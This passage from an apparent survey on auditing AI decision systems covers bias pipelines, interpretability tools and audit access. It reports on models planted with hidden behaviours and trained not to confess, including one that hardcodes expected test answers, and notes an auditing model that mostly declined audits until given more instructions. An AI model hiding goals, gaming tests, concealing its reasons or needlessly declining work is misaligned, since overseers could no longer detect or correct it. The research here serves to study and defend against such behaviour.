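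When a model mentions a factor in its explanation, that is weak evidence that the factor affected its decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) edited the cases that models had to decide, for example by raising a probability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged the increase in 92% to 97% of its rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. It may have weighed the increase and found it too small, so these explanations are not necessarily unsound. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that reached opposite answers to the same question in different runs gave nearly the same step-by-step reasoning. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Models can also invent reasons when asked for them. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, language models explaining another model's adverse decision did this when nothing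 in the prompt seemed to support a reason.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the problem's history to work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that models often rationalised stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotype. Reading the explanations more closely may not help much. According to *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), judges in a benchmark of rule-governed decisions spotted incomplete justifications at a rate near chance.

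The same paper points out that tests that change one factor at a time can penalize a correct explanation. Suppose the lender's instructions say to refuse anyone with an income below 1.5 or more than one missed payment, and an applicant fails on both counts. Removing either fact alone would not change the decision, so the test would treat both as unnecessary and give a lower score to an explanation that correctly named them.

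The evidence is more encouraging for one kind of stated reason, a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models make such edits for their own predictions, then ran the edited inputs to check whether they worked. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This does not contradict Young, who measured whether models disclose what influenced them, because these models only had to find a change that works. Such a change is still useful to the refused applicant, and the lender can check it by submitting the edited letter. But the model might correctly tell her that a higher income would have been enough without mentioning that a more formal letter would have been too.

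### A second model that tests behaviour

An auditor can ignore the stated reasons and test what changes the decision. With free text, somebody has to think of the factors and rewrite the files. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, have language models do both:

1. The auditor sorts the files into ten groups of similar texts and shows a language model three from each.
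2. The language model lists factors that might sway the decision, with instructions for adding each factor to a file or removing it.
3. The auditor drops any factor that the decision model already cites as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary answers.
4. For each remaining factor it makes two versions of every file in a sample, one with more of the factor and one with less, and collects the decisions. The sample doubles each round.
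5. It reports a factor if the decisions favour one version by more than chance would explain, and if the model cites the factor in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

The statistical test, McNemar's, uses only the files whose two versions got different decisions. Let b be the number approved only in the first version and c the number approved only in the second:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

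Suppose the auditor rewrites each of 2,500 loan letters in both a formal and an informal tone. The model approves 120 applicants only when the letter is formal and 60 only when it is informal. The approval rates then differ by 2.4 percentage points, and χ² is 20. A value at least that large would arise by chance about eight times in a million. An auditor testing 50 factors with a Bonferroni correction needs a probability below one in a thousand, so the effect of tone is well within the threshold. Random flips in the model's decisions do little harm, because on average they add equally to both counts.

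Arcuschin and colleagues ran the pipeline on seven language models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. In the loan task, a formal tone raised the approval rates of two versions of Google's Gemma 3 by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and signs of good English raised them by 3.5 and 4.8. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when the file mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair of otherwise identical files, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one file and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The gender and race effects again favoured women and minority applicants.

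To test the pipeline, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour or disfavour 20 factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly left out all 40 open ones. In the six cases it missed, it mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the factor.

A more troubling weakness is that the filter counts a factor as mentioned even when the model dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismisses demographic details, in one case as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". A model could therefore rely on ethnicity, call it irrelevant every time and stay off the list. A regulator interested in discrimination should look at every factor that affects decisions, whether or not the model mentions it.

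Rewriting also introduces errors. A version meant to signal better English may also sound richer or more careful, and a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, largely because of such side effects. The pipeline also cannot test factors that its language model never proposes. A factor that affects decisions may be legitimate, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge whether it is.

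The word-replacement test of Rauba and colleagues needs no hypotheses, because it swaps each word in the text for its nearest neighbours in meaning and scores the word by how far the answers shift. It could therefore reveal a dependence on a name that nobody suspected. It is poorly suited to tone or grammar, which are spread over the whole letter, and it needs many answers. With 300 words, five replacements per word and 20 answers per replacement, one applicant requires 30,000 answers. The method also averages p-values over the replacements, and such an average is not itself a p-value, so the scores are better for ranking words than for proving an effect. Rauba and colleagues give illustrative examples but no benchmark in which the right answer was known.

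A second model can also estimate how far to trust a particular output. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) studied language models that call software tools and write code. They had a separate open model read the same request and the proposed action, and used that model's probabilities as the confidence score. On 139 solutions to hard coding problems, this score ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 82.5% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the first model's stated confidence and 50% for chance. Across five easier datasets, the advantage averaged only about two percentage points. Estimating confidence by asking the first model the same question several times worked poorly for the models that gave the same answer in about 95% of cases.

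For hiring and credit this is at most a promising idea. Code can be checked by running tests, but nobody knows on the day of the decision whether an applicant would repay. A second model trained on similar text may also have the same biases as the first, and would then assign high confidence to a biased refusal. At best, a human reviewer could use the score to choose which files to open first, but it would not explain any of the decisions.

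### A second model that reads internals

The model's internals might reveal a factor missing from both the stated reasons and the auditor's list, if someone could translate them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) recounts that Bills and colleagues automated this translation in 2023 by showing a language model the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and having it write a description. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later work mostly describes "features" instead. A tool called a sparse autoencoder extracts these features by splitting the activations into many components, each active on few inputs.

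A description of a feature is often too broad if it is based only on the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system treats the description as a hypothesis to test. One agent searches for features that separate two groups of texts. Another writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, measures the activations, scores the description on seven criteria and revises it. The system first described one feature as being about technology and troubleshooting, then revised the description to informal French in that setting. If a human auditor found a feature labelled "reliable borrower" in a lender's model, this kind of test could show that the feature actually responds to formal English.

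A revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the writer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are less impressive than they look because up to four revised descriptions competed with a single original. If all five were equally good and the ranking random, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. The models also wrote their revisions to meet the same criteria used in the ranking. The French example is better evidence that the method can work than these percentages.

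A newer approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can give such an "activation oracle" the activations at one word and get a description in plain language. The oracle is quick to use but, like any other explainer, can be wrong.

Changing the internals gives stronger evidence than describing them. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's activations over texts with Black-coded and white-coded names and used the scaled difference as a direction, u. For any activation vector v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies towards one group or the other. They then moved every activation to the midpoint b between the groups:

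v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) · u

They did the same for gender. With both signals neutralised, the gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test on the open models. The correction also worked on anonymised résumés where the only hint of race was membership of a college alumni network, such as Morehouse's, a historically Black college. Since the direction came from names in a different dataset, this is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college and used it. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it only tests attributes that the auditor has thought to look for.

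Readable descriptions are also easy to misuse. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) had a small language model write audit reports on 60 policy passages, using summaries of another model's internals as evidence. The reports cited about ten items each when the evidence came from the right case, and almost as many when Yoo secretly swapped in evidence from a different case. Of the 60 reports with swapped evidence, 39 scored high both for correct conclusions and for misuse of evidence. The writer model could reach the conclusions from the passage itself, so the irrelevant citations didn't make them visibly worse. A larger model might notice the swap, but someone who receives such a report about a loan model shouldn't treat citations of internal features as support without checking them.

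### Auditing games and AuditBench

To compare these tools, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know. In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues (2025), four human teams investigated a language model that its developers had trained to pursue a hidden objective, and three found it. Such a game needs skilled people, and each team can play only once because it then knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the teams with automated agents.

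In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. For each behaviour, they trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods, the stricter of which also penalised confessions directly. The benchmark has one model for each combination of behaviour and training methods, 56 in total.

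The investigating agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the audited model and set its instructions. In most runs it gets one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it must name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeds if any of them is right. Three of the black-box tools change the form of the conversation. In text completion, the audited model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the audited model's answer. Each tool also comes in a version with "scaffolding", in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

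| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolding helped because the agent used the plain tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill an answer, it often supplied words that the audited model would have written anyway. With scaffolding, the helper model did this work for the agent and explored far more widely. User sampling with scaffolding exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the milder concealment training. The audited model kept inventing users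 who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated staff of different companies.

Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, they raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one of these cases, the agent found a hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, compared with one of 16 with chat alone, though it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two scaffolded tools. With the stricter concealment training, the internal tools made the agent slightly worse on average. On the hardest models, which were trained on example conversations and given the stricter concealment training, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

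Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool surfaces and what the agent does with it. One cause is that agents don't use the tool, and another is that the tool distracts them. Agents that read Petri's summaries probed the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of those runs they used the probes to test ideas taken from Petri. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its internal features pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. *Audit tools of the trade*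 (2026) reports that Petri's own results on coding agents can also depend on the context that the auditor receives.

### From planted behaviours to hiring and credit

None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours is a bias in decisions about people, and auditing for such a bias could be harder in some ways and easier in others. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the narrow training used to plant the behaviours tends to leave compact, readable traces in a model's internals. A preference for formal English that a model picked up from billions of documents is probably more diffuse, so tools that read internals may do worse on it. But lenders do not normally train a model to deny its preferences, so an auditor of a loan model may not face the concealment that made AuditBench's hardest models difficult to audit.

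The size of the effect matters more than either point. An agent can notice flattery in conversation because a flattering model flatters in nearly every answer, but a bias of four percentage points is invisible in any single decision. If changing the name flips the decision in 10% of files, 7% one way and 3% the other, an auditor needs about 490 pairs of files for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the 5% significance level. An agent that chats with the model a few dozen times will almost certainly miss it, however good its tools for reading the model's internals are. The pipeline of Arcuschin and colleagues suits hiring and credit decisions better, because it uses a language model only to propose the factors and checks them with a fixed statistical test.

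AuditBench's success rates also don't measure false alarms, which would matter to a lender with a sound model. All 56 models had something to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A regulator who received ten guesses about a real loan model would have to test each one, and might find that all ten were wrong.

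## What access an auditor needs, and how its own work is checked

In most runs of the stroke test, the language model could query the models with any patient it invented but never saw their weights. Researchers disagree about whether such black-box access is enough for an audit. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to also see a system's internals and records of how its developers built it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it works for any kind of model and gives evidence about how the model being audited behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

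### Queries or weights

Casper and colleagues mainly object that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about the rest of a model's behaviour without further assumptions. Suppose the lender's model also took the loan amount as an input, and approved anyone who asked for exactly 7,413 euros. An auditor that tried 1,000 different whole amounts up to 10,000 would have a 10% chance of finding this rule. If the rule also required one particular postcode out of 10,000, an auditor that tried 1,000 different combinations of amount and postcode would have a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

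Someone who can read the loan formula can also prove things about it. Income appears once, with a coefficient of 1.0, so a higher income never lowers the score. Queries alone couldn't prove this, however many failed to find an exception. Programs called formal verifiers can prove similar things about neural networks. Given an exact rule, they either prove that the network obeys it or return a case that breaks it. Nusrat and Nusrat expect that a verifier would have done better than the language model on their small radiotherapy networks, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. They also warn that someone can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals. Even with access to the weights, an auditor may therefore be unable to guarantee how a large model behaves.

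Casper and colleagues add that the auditor's choice of inputs biases the results, that outputs reveal little about how to repair a fault, and that an outsider cannot separate the model from the filters around it. The last point matters much more to whoever has to fix the system than to the applicant, who gets the whole system's decision whichever part produced it.

In tests from 2026, querying a model worked about as well as or better than reading its weights, at least for small models. When Liu and Yang gave Astra the weights of two of their stroke networks, its surrogates had a mean R² of 0.951, compared with 0.947 through queries alone. Nusrat and Nusrat's auditor found most planted flaws faster by testing than by reading weights. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent also did best with black-box tools on the much larger language models of AuditBench.

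Most of the planted flaws in the stroke and radiotherapy tests affected at least a few per cent of cases, and the auditor received exact scores. Under those conditions, an auditor can find a fault in a credit model through queries alone. Yes-or-no answers are also enough, but they require more queries. With scores, two queries show that a short stay lowers the score of an applicant with one missed payment by 0.5. Without scores, the auditor has to find the lowest income at which the lender approves each kind of applicant, which is 2.3 for newcomers and 1.8 for settled people. If incomes run from 0 to 10, finding both thresholds to a precision of 0.01 takes about 20 queries.

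White-box access is worth demanding when the fault could be very rare or when a regulator wants a proof. It can also help with a language model that reads letters, because no list of test letters covers everything the model might react to. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier can predict from the chatbot's internal activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against flattery than a set of neutral answers. A regulator could apply the same test to an applicant's ethnic origin.

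Developers fear that white-box access would leak their models. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce this risk, such as letting auditors run analyses on the developer's own servers without copying the weights, or having them work in a secure room on site. On-site inspection has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. But it costs more, and nobody has yet designed an interface for running analyses that is both flexible and safe, since some intermediate results would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. These are reasons to limit white-box audits to important cases, but trade secrecy alone is a weak reason to refuse them.

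### Data, documents and decision logs

An auditor can't answer some questions from the model alone, even with full access to it. In Liu and Yang's simulated network with unrecorded deaths, Astra correctly reported that older women farmers had unusually low predicted risks. The same pattern would appear if these women actually survived more often. Someone has to find out how the region records deaths to tell whether the low predictions reflect missing records or better survival.

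Casper and colleagues call access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box access". This material helps an auditor decide where to look. If a lender's documents show that it left young adults out of the training data, the auditor can start with that group instead of searching thousands of subgroups.

Decision logs record what happened to real people. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied what a log must contain, with language-model agents in mind. They prove that if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule depends on, nobody can determine from the log whether the organisation followed the rule, however many entries there are. This applies equally to lenders. For example, a lender may require a human reviewer to open each file before a refusal goes out. If its log records the score and time of each refusal but not when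 anyone opened the file, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the lender met this requirement. For the refused applicant, a useful entry would include the inputs as the model received them, the model's version, the score of −0.3, the threshold of 0 and whatever the reviewer did.

| Question about the lender's model | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Would a longer stay have reversed this refusal? | Queries |
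| Does the model approve fewer newcomers? | Queries and a realistic population of files |
| Can a higher income ever lower the score? | The formula or weights, for a proof |
| Do newcomers with a missed payment really default more often? | Repayment records |
| Did someone include the address in order to exclude immigrants? | Documents and correspondence |
| Which version of the model refused this applicant? | Decision logs |

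### Whether the audited model is the one in use

An organisation may show an auditor a different model from the one it applies to real people. The simplest safeguard is a commitment, which takes almost no computation. Before the audit, for example, a lender computes a hash of its model file, a short string that works like a fingerprint, and deposits it with the regulator. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the lender cannot later substitute another file unnoticed.

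A hash of the weights doesn't cover how the lender runs them. Some of the networks that Claude repaired for Nusrat and Nusrat failed only in low-precision arithmetic, with the same weights. The commitment should therefore also include the number format, the preparation of the inputs and the decision threshold.

A commitment alone also doesn't prove that the lender used the committed model to make its decisions. To check, an auditor can draw past cases at random from the log, rerun them through the committed model and compare the results with the actual decisions. If a different model had changed 1% of the decisions, a sample of 299 cases would contain at least one mismatch with 95% probability. This check requires the lender to store every applicant's data in a form that allows a rerun, which creates a privacy risk.

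Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection for the log itself. At the lowest, anyone can alter an entry without leaving a trace. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the hash of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it. Digital signatures let an outsider verify entries without relying on the lender's system. In Nian and colleagues' tests on agents, checking each action in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds. But a signature only shows that nobody has changed an entry since the lender signed it. The lender could have signed a false entry, which comparing the log with the letters applicants received would help to expose.

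A lender can use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that the model it committed to gives a particular output for a particular input, without revealing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method suits a small credit model better than a large language model. The proof doesn't verify the input, so a lender could produce a valid proof for a loan it wrongly refused because its records showed a missed payment that never happened.

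### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants who pool their decisions can detect a difference between groups. Checking the explanations they received is much harder, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) show in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. Their auditor has a random sample of cases, with the decision and the explanation for each, and cannot choose cases of its own. An explanation consists of a region R around the applicant's file and a simple rule g that should match the decision model f within it. Its local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

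L(x) = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

Suppose the lender writes in a letter, "We refuse newcomers with one missed payment and an income between 1.9 and 2.1." To test this, the applicants need other people who fit that description. If one applicant in 1,000 fits it, a pool of 1,000 letters contains one match on average, which may be the letter being tested. Finding 30 such people would take about 30,000 letters.

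Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this difficulty is general. Their auditor must estimate how often the local loss exceeds a chosen limit. In the worst case, the number of cases it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. λ can be tiny when a model has many inputs. In one constructed example with d inputs, any linear explanation of certain cases is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. For 25 inputs, the number in the stroke models, that limit is one person in 282 billion.

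They conclude that groups of users can never guarantee the explanations of such models, and that only an outside auditor with more access could. Query access may be enough. If an auditor knows the region an explanation covers, it can invent 300 realistic files inside that region, and if the lender's rule is right for all of them, it is very probably right for at least 99% of such files. The auditor must know the region, which LIME explanations rarely state. Shapley attributions have no region and fall outside the theorem, but an auditor can recompute them if it has query access, the baseline and the method's settings.

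A rule that matches the model may still mislead. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that matching the model is necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient.

### Checking an auditor that nobody can read

A language model such as Astra is far harder to understand than any credit model. If people cannot follow the lender's model, asking them to trust Astra instead seems only to move the problem. The Etzionis had "no new answer" to this difficulty.

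There is a partial reply, because some claims are much easier to check than to find. Suppose the auditor reports that a short stay and a missed payment together cost an applicant an extra 0.5. With income at 2.0, anyone can test this with four queries:

| | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Long stay | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Short stay | 1.0 | −0.3 |

A short stay makes no difference in the left-hand column and lowers the score by 0.5 in the right-hand one, so the report is correct. Finding the combination among 300 yes/no inputs by brute force would take 45,151 queries for a single starting file: one for the file itself, 300 with one change and 44,850 with two. A person who reruns the four queries doesn't need to trust the auditor or know how it found the combination.

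Nusrat and Nusrat checked all 49 faults that their auditors reported by sampling new requests from the region each report described. They confirmed 37, found 8 partly right and rejected 4. A checking program can also be wrong. One of their stricter rules required the network to err in at least 80% of the region, so it rejected a correct report about a network that erred in only 54%. But people can read a short program and argue about its threshold, which they cannot do with a language model's billions of weights.

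The reply fails for a claim that no serious flaw exists, because no short list of queries can confirm that claim, although one counterexample would refute it. If 3,000 random applicants reveal no error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, the language model needed about 275,000 tokens and 38 minutes to clear one healthy network, and readers could not quickly confirm that verdict without the written rules.

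A claim to have found the real reason for a decision is also hard to check. Queries can confirm all three of the refused applicant's counterfactuals, but the outputs give no basis for calling any one of them the real reason.

Citing a model's internals can make a claim look better supported than it is. In Yoo's test of policy reports, reviewers rated how well the text supported each report's claims. Reports with internal evidence scored 3.25 out of 5, while reports with ordinary evidence from the text scored 4.52. Of the 39 mostly correct reports that misused evidence from the wrong case, only three included a warning that the evidence was weak.

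### Testing the auditor

When nobody can check an auditor's claim directly, people have to rely on the auditor's record on models with known faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran an early systematic test of this kind in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They trained an image classifier on birds in front of skies and dogs in front of bamboo forests. The classifier then sorted empty backgrounds into the two classes with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the planted flaw. Attribution methods, including LIME and SHAP, highlighted the backgrounds.

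The same methods did badly on a different flaw. Adebayo and colleagues gave 10% of the training pictures the wrong label and compared each mislabelled picture's attribution with the one it received when its label was correct. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so the methods would probably not have revealed the errors. An auditor's success in finding one kind of flaw is therefore poor evidence that it will find another.

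To measure false alarms, the test needs sound models as controls alongside the models with planted flaws. Sound models are hard to make. Three networks that Nusrat and Nusrat had intended to be sound made between 2,742 and 5,803 errors on the test requests, so the researchers had to train new ones. A regulator testing an auditor for credit models would find this even harder, because no rulebook defines a sound credit model. The regulator could instead plant flaws in copies of the lender's model and see which flaws the auditor finds.

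The auditor must also be unable to guess the answer. Nusrat and Nusrat gave Claude the written rules without the weights and asked what was probably wrong. In all three attempts it picked the most complicated rule, which concerned the mandible. A report that names this rule is therefore weaker evidence that Claude has found something in the network. Before their stroke test, Liu and Yang discovered that the querying tool's error messages revealed which layer contained the planted flaw, and they removed the leak.

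Showing that an auditor is reliable takes many trials. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 4% of flaws, a regulator would need to plant 74 flaws, and the auditor would need to find them all. The result would apply only to flaws similar in kind and size to the planted ones.

### Adding a second auditor

Suppose two auditors each miss 4% of flawed models, about the rate in the stroke test. If their errors are independent, both miss the same flaw in 0.04 × 0.04, or 0.16%, of cases. If they always err on the same models, they still miss 4% together. In between, with a miss rate of m and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the joint rate is

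m² + ρ · m(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.1 it is 0.54%, more than three times the figure for independent errors. With 0.5 it is 2.1%.

Running the same auditor again is a poor substitute for using a second one. Astra's three runs on each flawed stroke model always gave the same answer about the planted flaw, so repetition would not have caught the one flaw it missed, which Liu and Yang's script did catch. However, a second language model may make the same errors as the first. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, all four false claims concerned the mandible rule and came from two different Claude models.

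A script can make the same mistake as a language model. In the network with unrecorded deaths, two other OpenAI models and Liu and Yang's script all put the age limit for the affected women at 70 instead of 65. Someone comparing the three reports could mistake their agreement for strong confirmation.

Auditors that use different methods are more likely to make independent errors. Nusrat and Nusrat studied three networks with hidden triggers. Claude identified one by reading its weights and a different one by testing, although the second success depended on how densely the researchers sampled the trigger region when they scored it. Three networks are far too few to estimate how correlated the two methods' errors are, but the results show why a regulator might combine the methods.

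A second auditor also adds false alarms. Suppose each of two independent auditors wrongly flags 20% of sound models and misses 4% of flawed ones. If a flag from either auditor counts, the pair wrongly flags 36% of sound models and misses 0.16% of flawed ones. If both must agree, the pair wrongly flags only 4% of sound models but misses 7.8% of flawed ones. When a program can recheck the auditors' claims, it is better to accept reports from either auditor and have the program discard the false ones.

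### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that developers carried out most evaluations of their proprietary systems themselves and disclosed the results selectively. Hiring outside auditors doesn't prevent selective disclosure if a lender can choose which audit to publish. Suppose a lender with a flawed model privately commissions ten auditors, each with an independent 4% chance of missing the flaw. The chance that at least one gives the model a clean report is 34%. Independent errors help a regulator who reads all ten reports, because other auditors are likely to catch a flaw that one misses, but they also give the lender more chances to get a clean report to publish.

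Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditing as a model. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets rules on auditors' independence, audit firms must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and follow its standards, and the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces the rules. Companies still pay their own auditors, so these rules limit the conflict of interest but don't remove it. For automated audits, a regulator could go further by assigning the auditor, or by requiring lenders to register each audit before it starts and file every result.

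The filing should include the auditor's version, its instructions, what it could access and how many queries it could send. In Liu and Yang's simulations, adding one paragraph of instructions made Astra complete audits it had mostly declined before. A lender that writes the instructions can therefore influence the outcome even if someone else chose the auditor.

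## What people can understand of a complex model

A person can check a single claim about the lender's model with a few queries, without understanding the rest of the model. Applicants and human reviewers usually want to understand more, and researchers have tried to measure how much more they can understand.

### Testing whether someone understands

Researchers can't observe understanding directly, so they test what people can do. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a strict standard called simulatability, which a model meets if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. The loan formula meets this standard because a reader can calculate −0.3 by hand. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, and that a model's size doesn't always determine how much work one prediction takes.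 A decision tree that asks ten yes/no questions about each applicant can contain 1,023 different questions, so a person could follow one applicant through it without being able to keep the whole tree in mind.

Experiments mostly use a looser test, forward simulation, in which people guess the output without doing the arithmetic. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds counterfactual simulation, in which people change an input so that the output changes. The refused applicant needs this second ability. A human reviewer also needs to spot the model's mistakes, which takes more than predicting its output. Someone who can reproduce the loan formula perfectly knows what it will decide about an applicant, but not whether that applicant would repay.

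People can feel that they understand a model without understanding it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that an incorrect explanation can give people a coherent understanding of the wrong input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. Only two clearly helped people predict the model's behavior. LIME helped on tabular data, and a prototype-based method helped in the counterfactual test. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

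### Readable models and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 3,800 people saw a model's estimates of apartment prices in New York and then gave their own. The researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, and all versions of the model gave the same rounded estimates for the typical ones.

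In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at predicting its estimates. But they followed their model no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the estimates people made after seeing its output.

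The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a large error. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model came closest to the actual price, followed by people with a black box and then people with a readable model.

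A second experiment with lower prices gave similar results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the readable versions no longer did any harm. In the fourth, a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. Consistent with this, people who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at predicting the model's output in the first two experiments.

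The participants were lay people who were paid a few dollars and worked with one kind of model, so loan officers might do better. Still, the experiments distinguish knowing a model's formula from spotting errors in its inputs, two abilities that are easy to confuse. A reviewer who can recite the loan formula may be less likely than one who can't to notice that an income of 20 is a typing error for 2.0.

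### Explanations written or discussed by language models

Newer studies test whether a language model can make explanations easier to understand. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explainers produce, including one about credit risk. Each person saw every chart both with and without text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. When the text was included, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

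Nobody tested whether the participants actually understood the models better. Their trust rose although the models and predictions had not changed, and the statistical analysis linked nearly all of that rise to the feeling of understanding. The texts may also have worked partly as advertising, since the prompt included a request for "any relevant accuracy improvements", and the text about faulty circuit boards reported that such charts had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%.

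In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people yes/no questions with GPT-4's answers and asked them to predict how GPT-4 would answer related questions. When people also saw GPT-4's explanations of its first answers, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but their figures are much stronger evidence that explanations raise confidence than that they improve understanding.

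In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), people who could question a language model about a prediction model did no better on any measure than people given a page of written questions and answers, even though they could ask about what they had missed. The 42 participants, half in each group, predicted bicycle rentals with a readable model that the researchers had deliberately weakened by training it on less data. Afterwards, without either kind of help, participants answered about 48% of questions on the model's workings correctly, where guessing would give 20%. They picked out the model's weak spots 33% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121.

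These results are preliminary and come from a small sample. No group went without help, and everyone had practised on 16 cases with the true figures, so the practice may explain much of what they learned. The healthcare workers who used TalkToModel did much better than those with a dashboard, but they could use the tool while they answered. A conversational explainer may help people look things up without teaching them how the model behaves.

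Explaining a model through conversation can make people more likely to follow its advice. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people decided on loan applications with advice from an AI system. Those who could discuss the explanations in a chat tended to rely on the system more than those with a dashboard, which improves decisions only when the advice is right.

### Length against faithfulness

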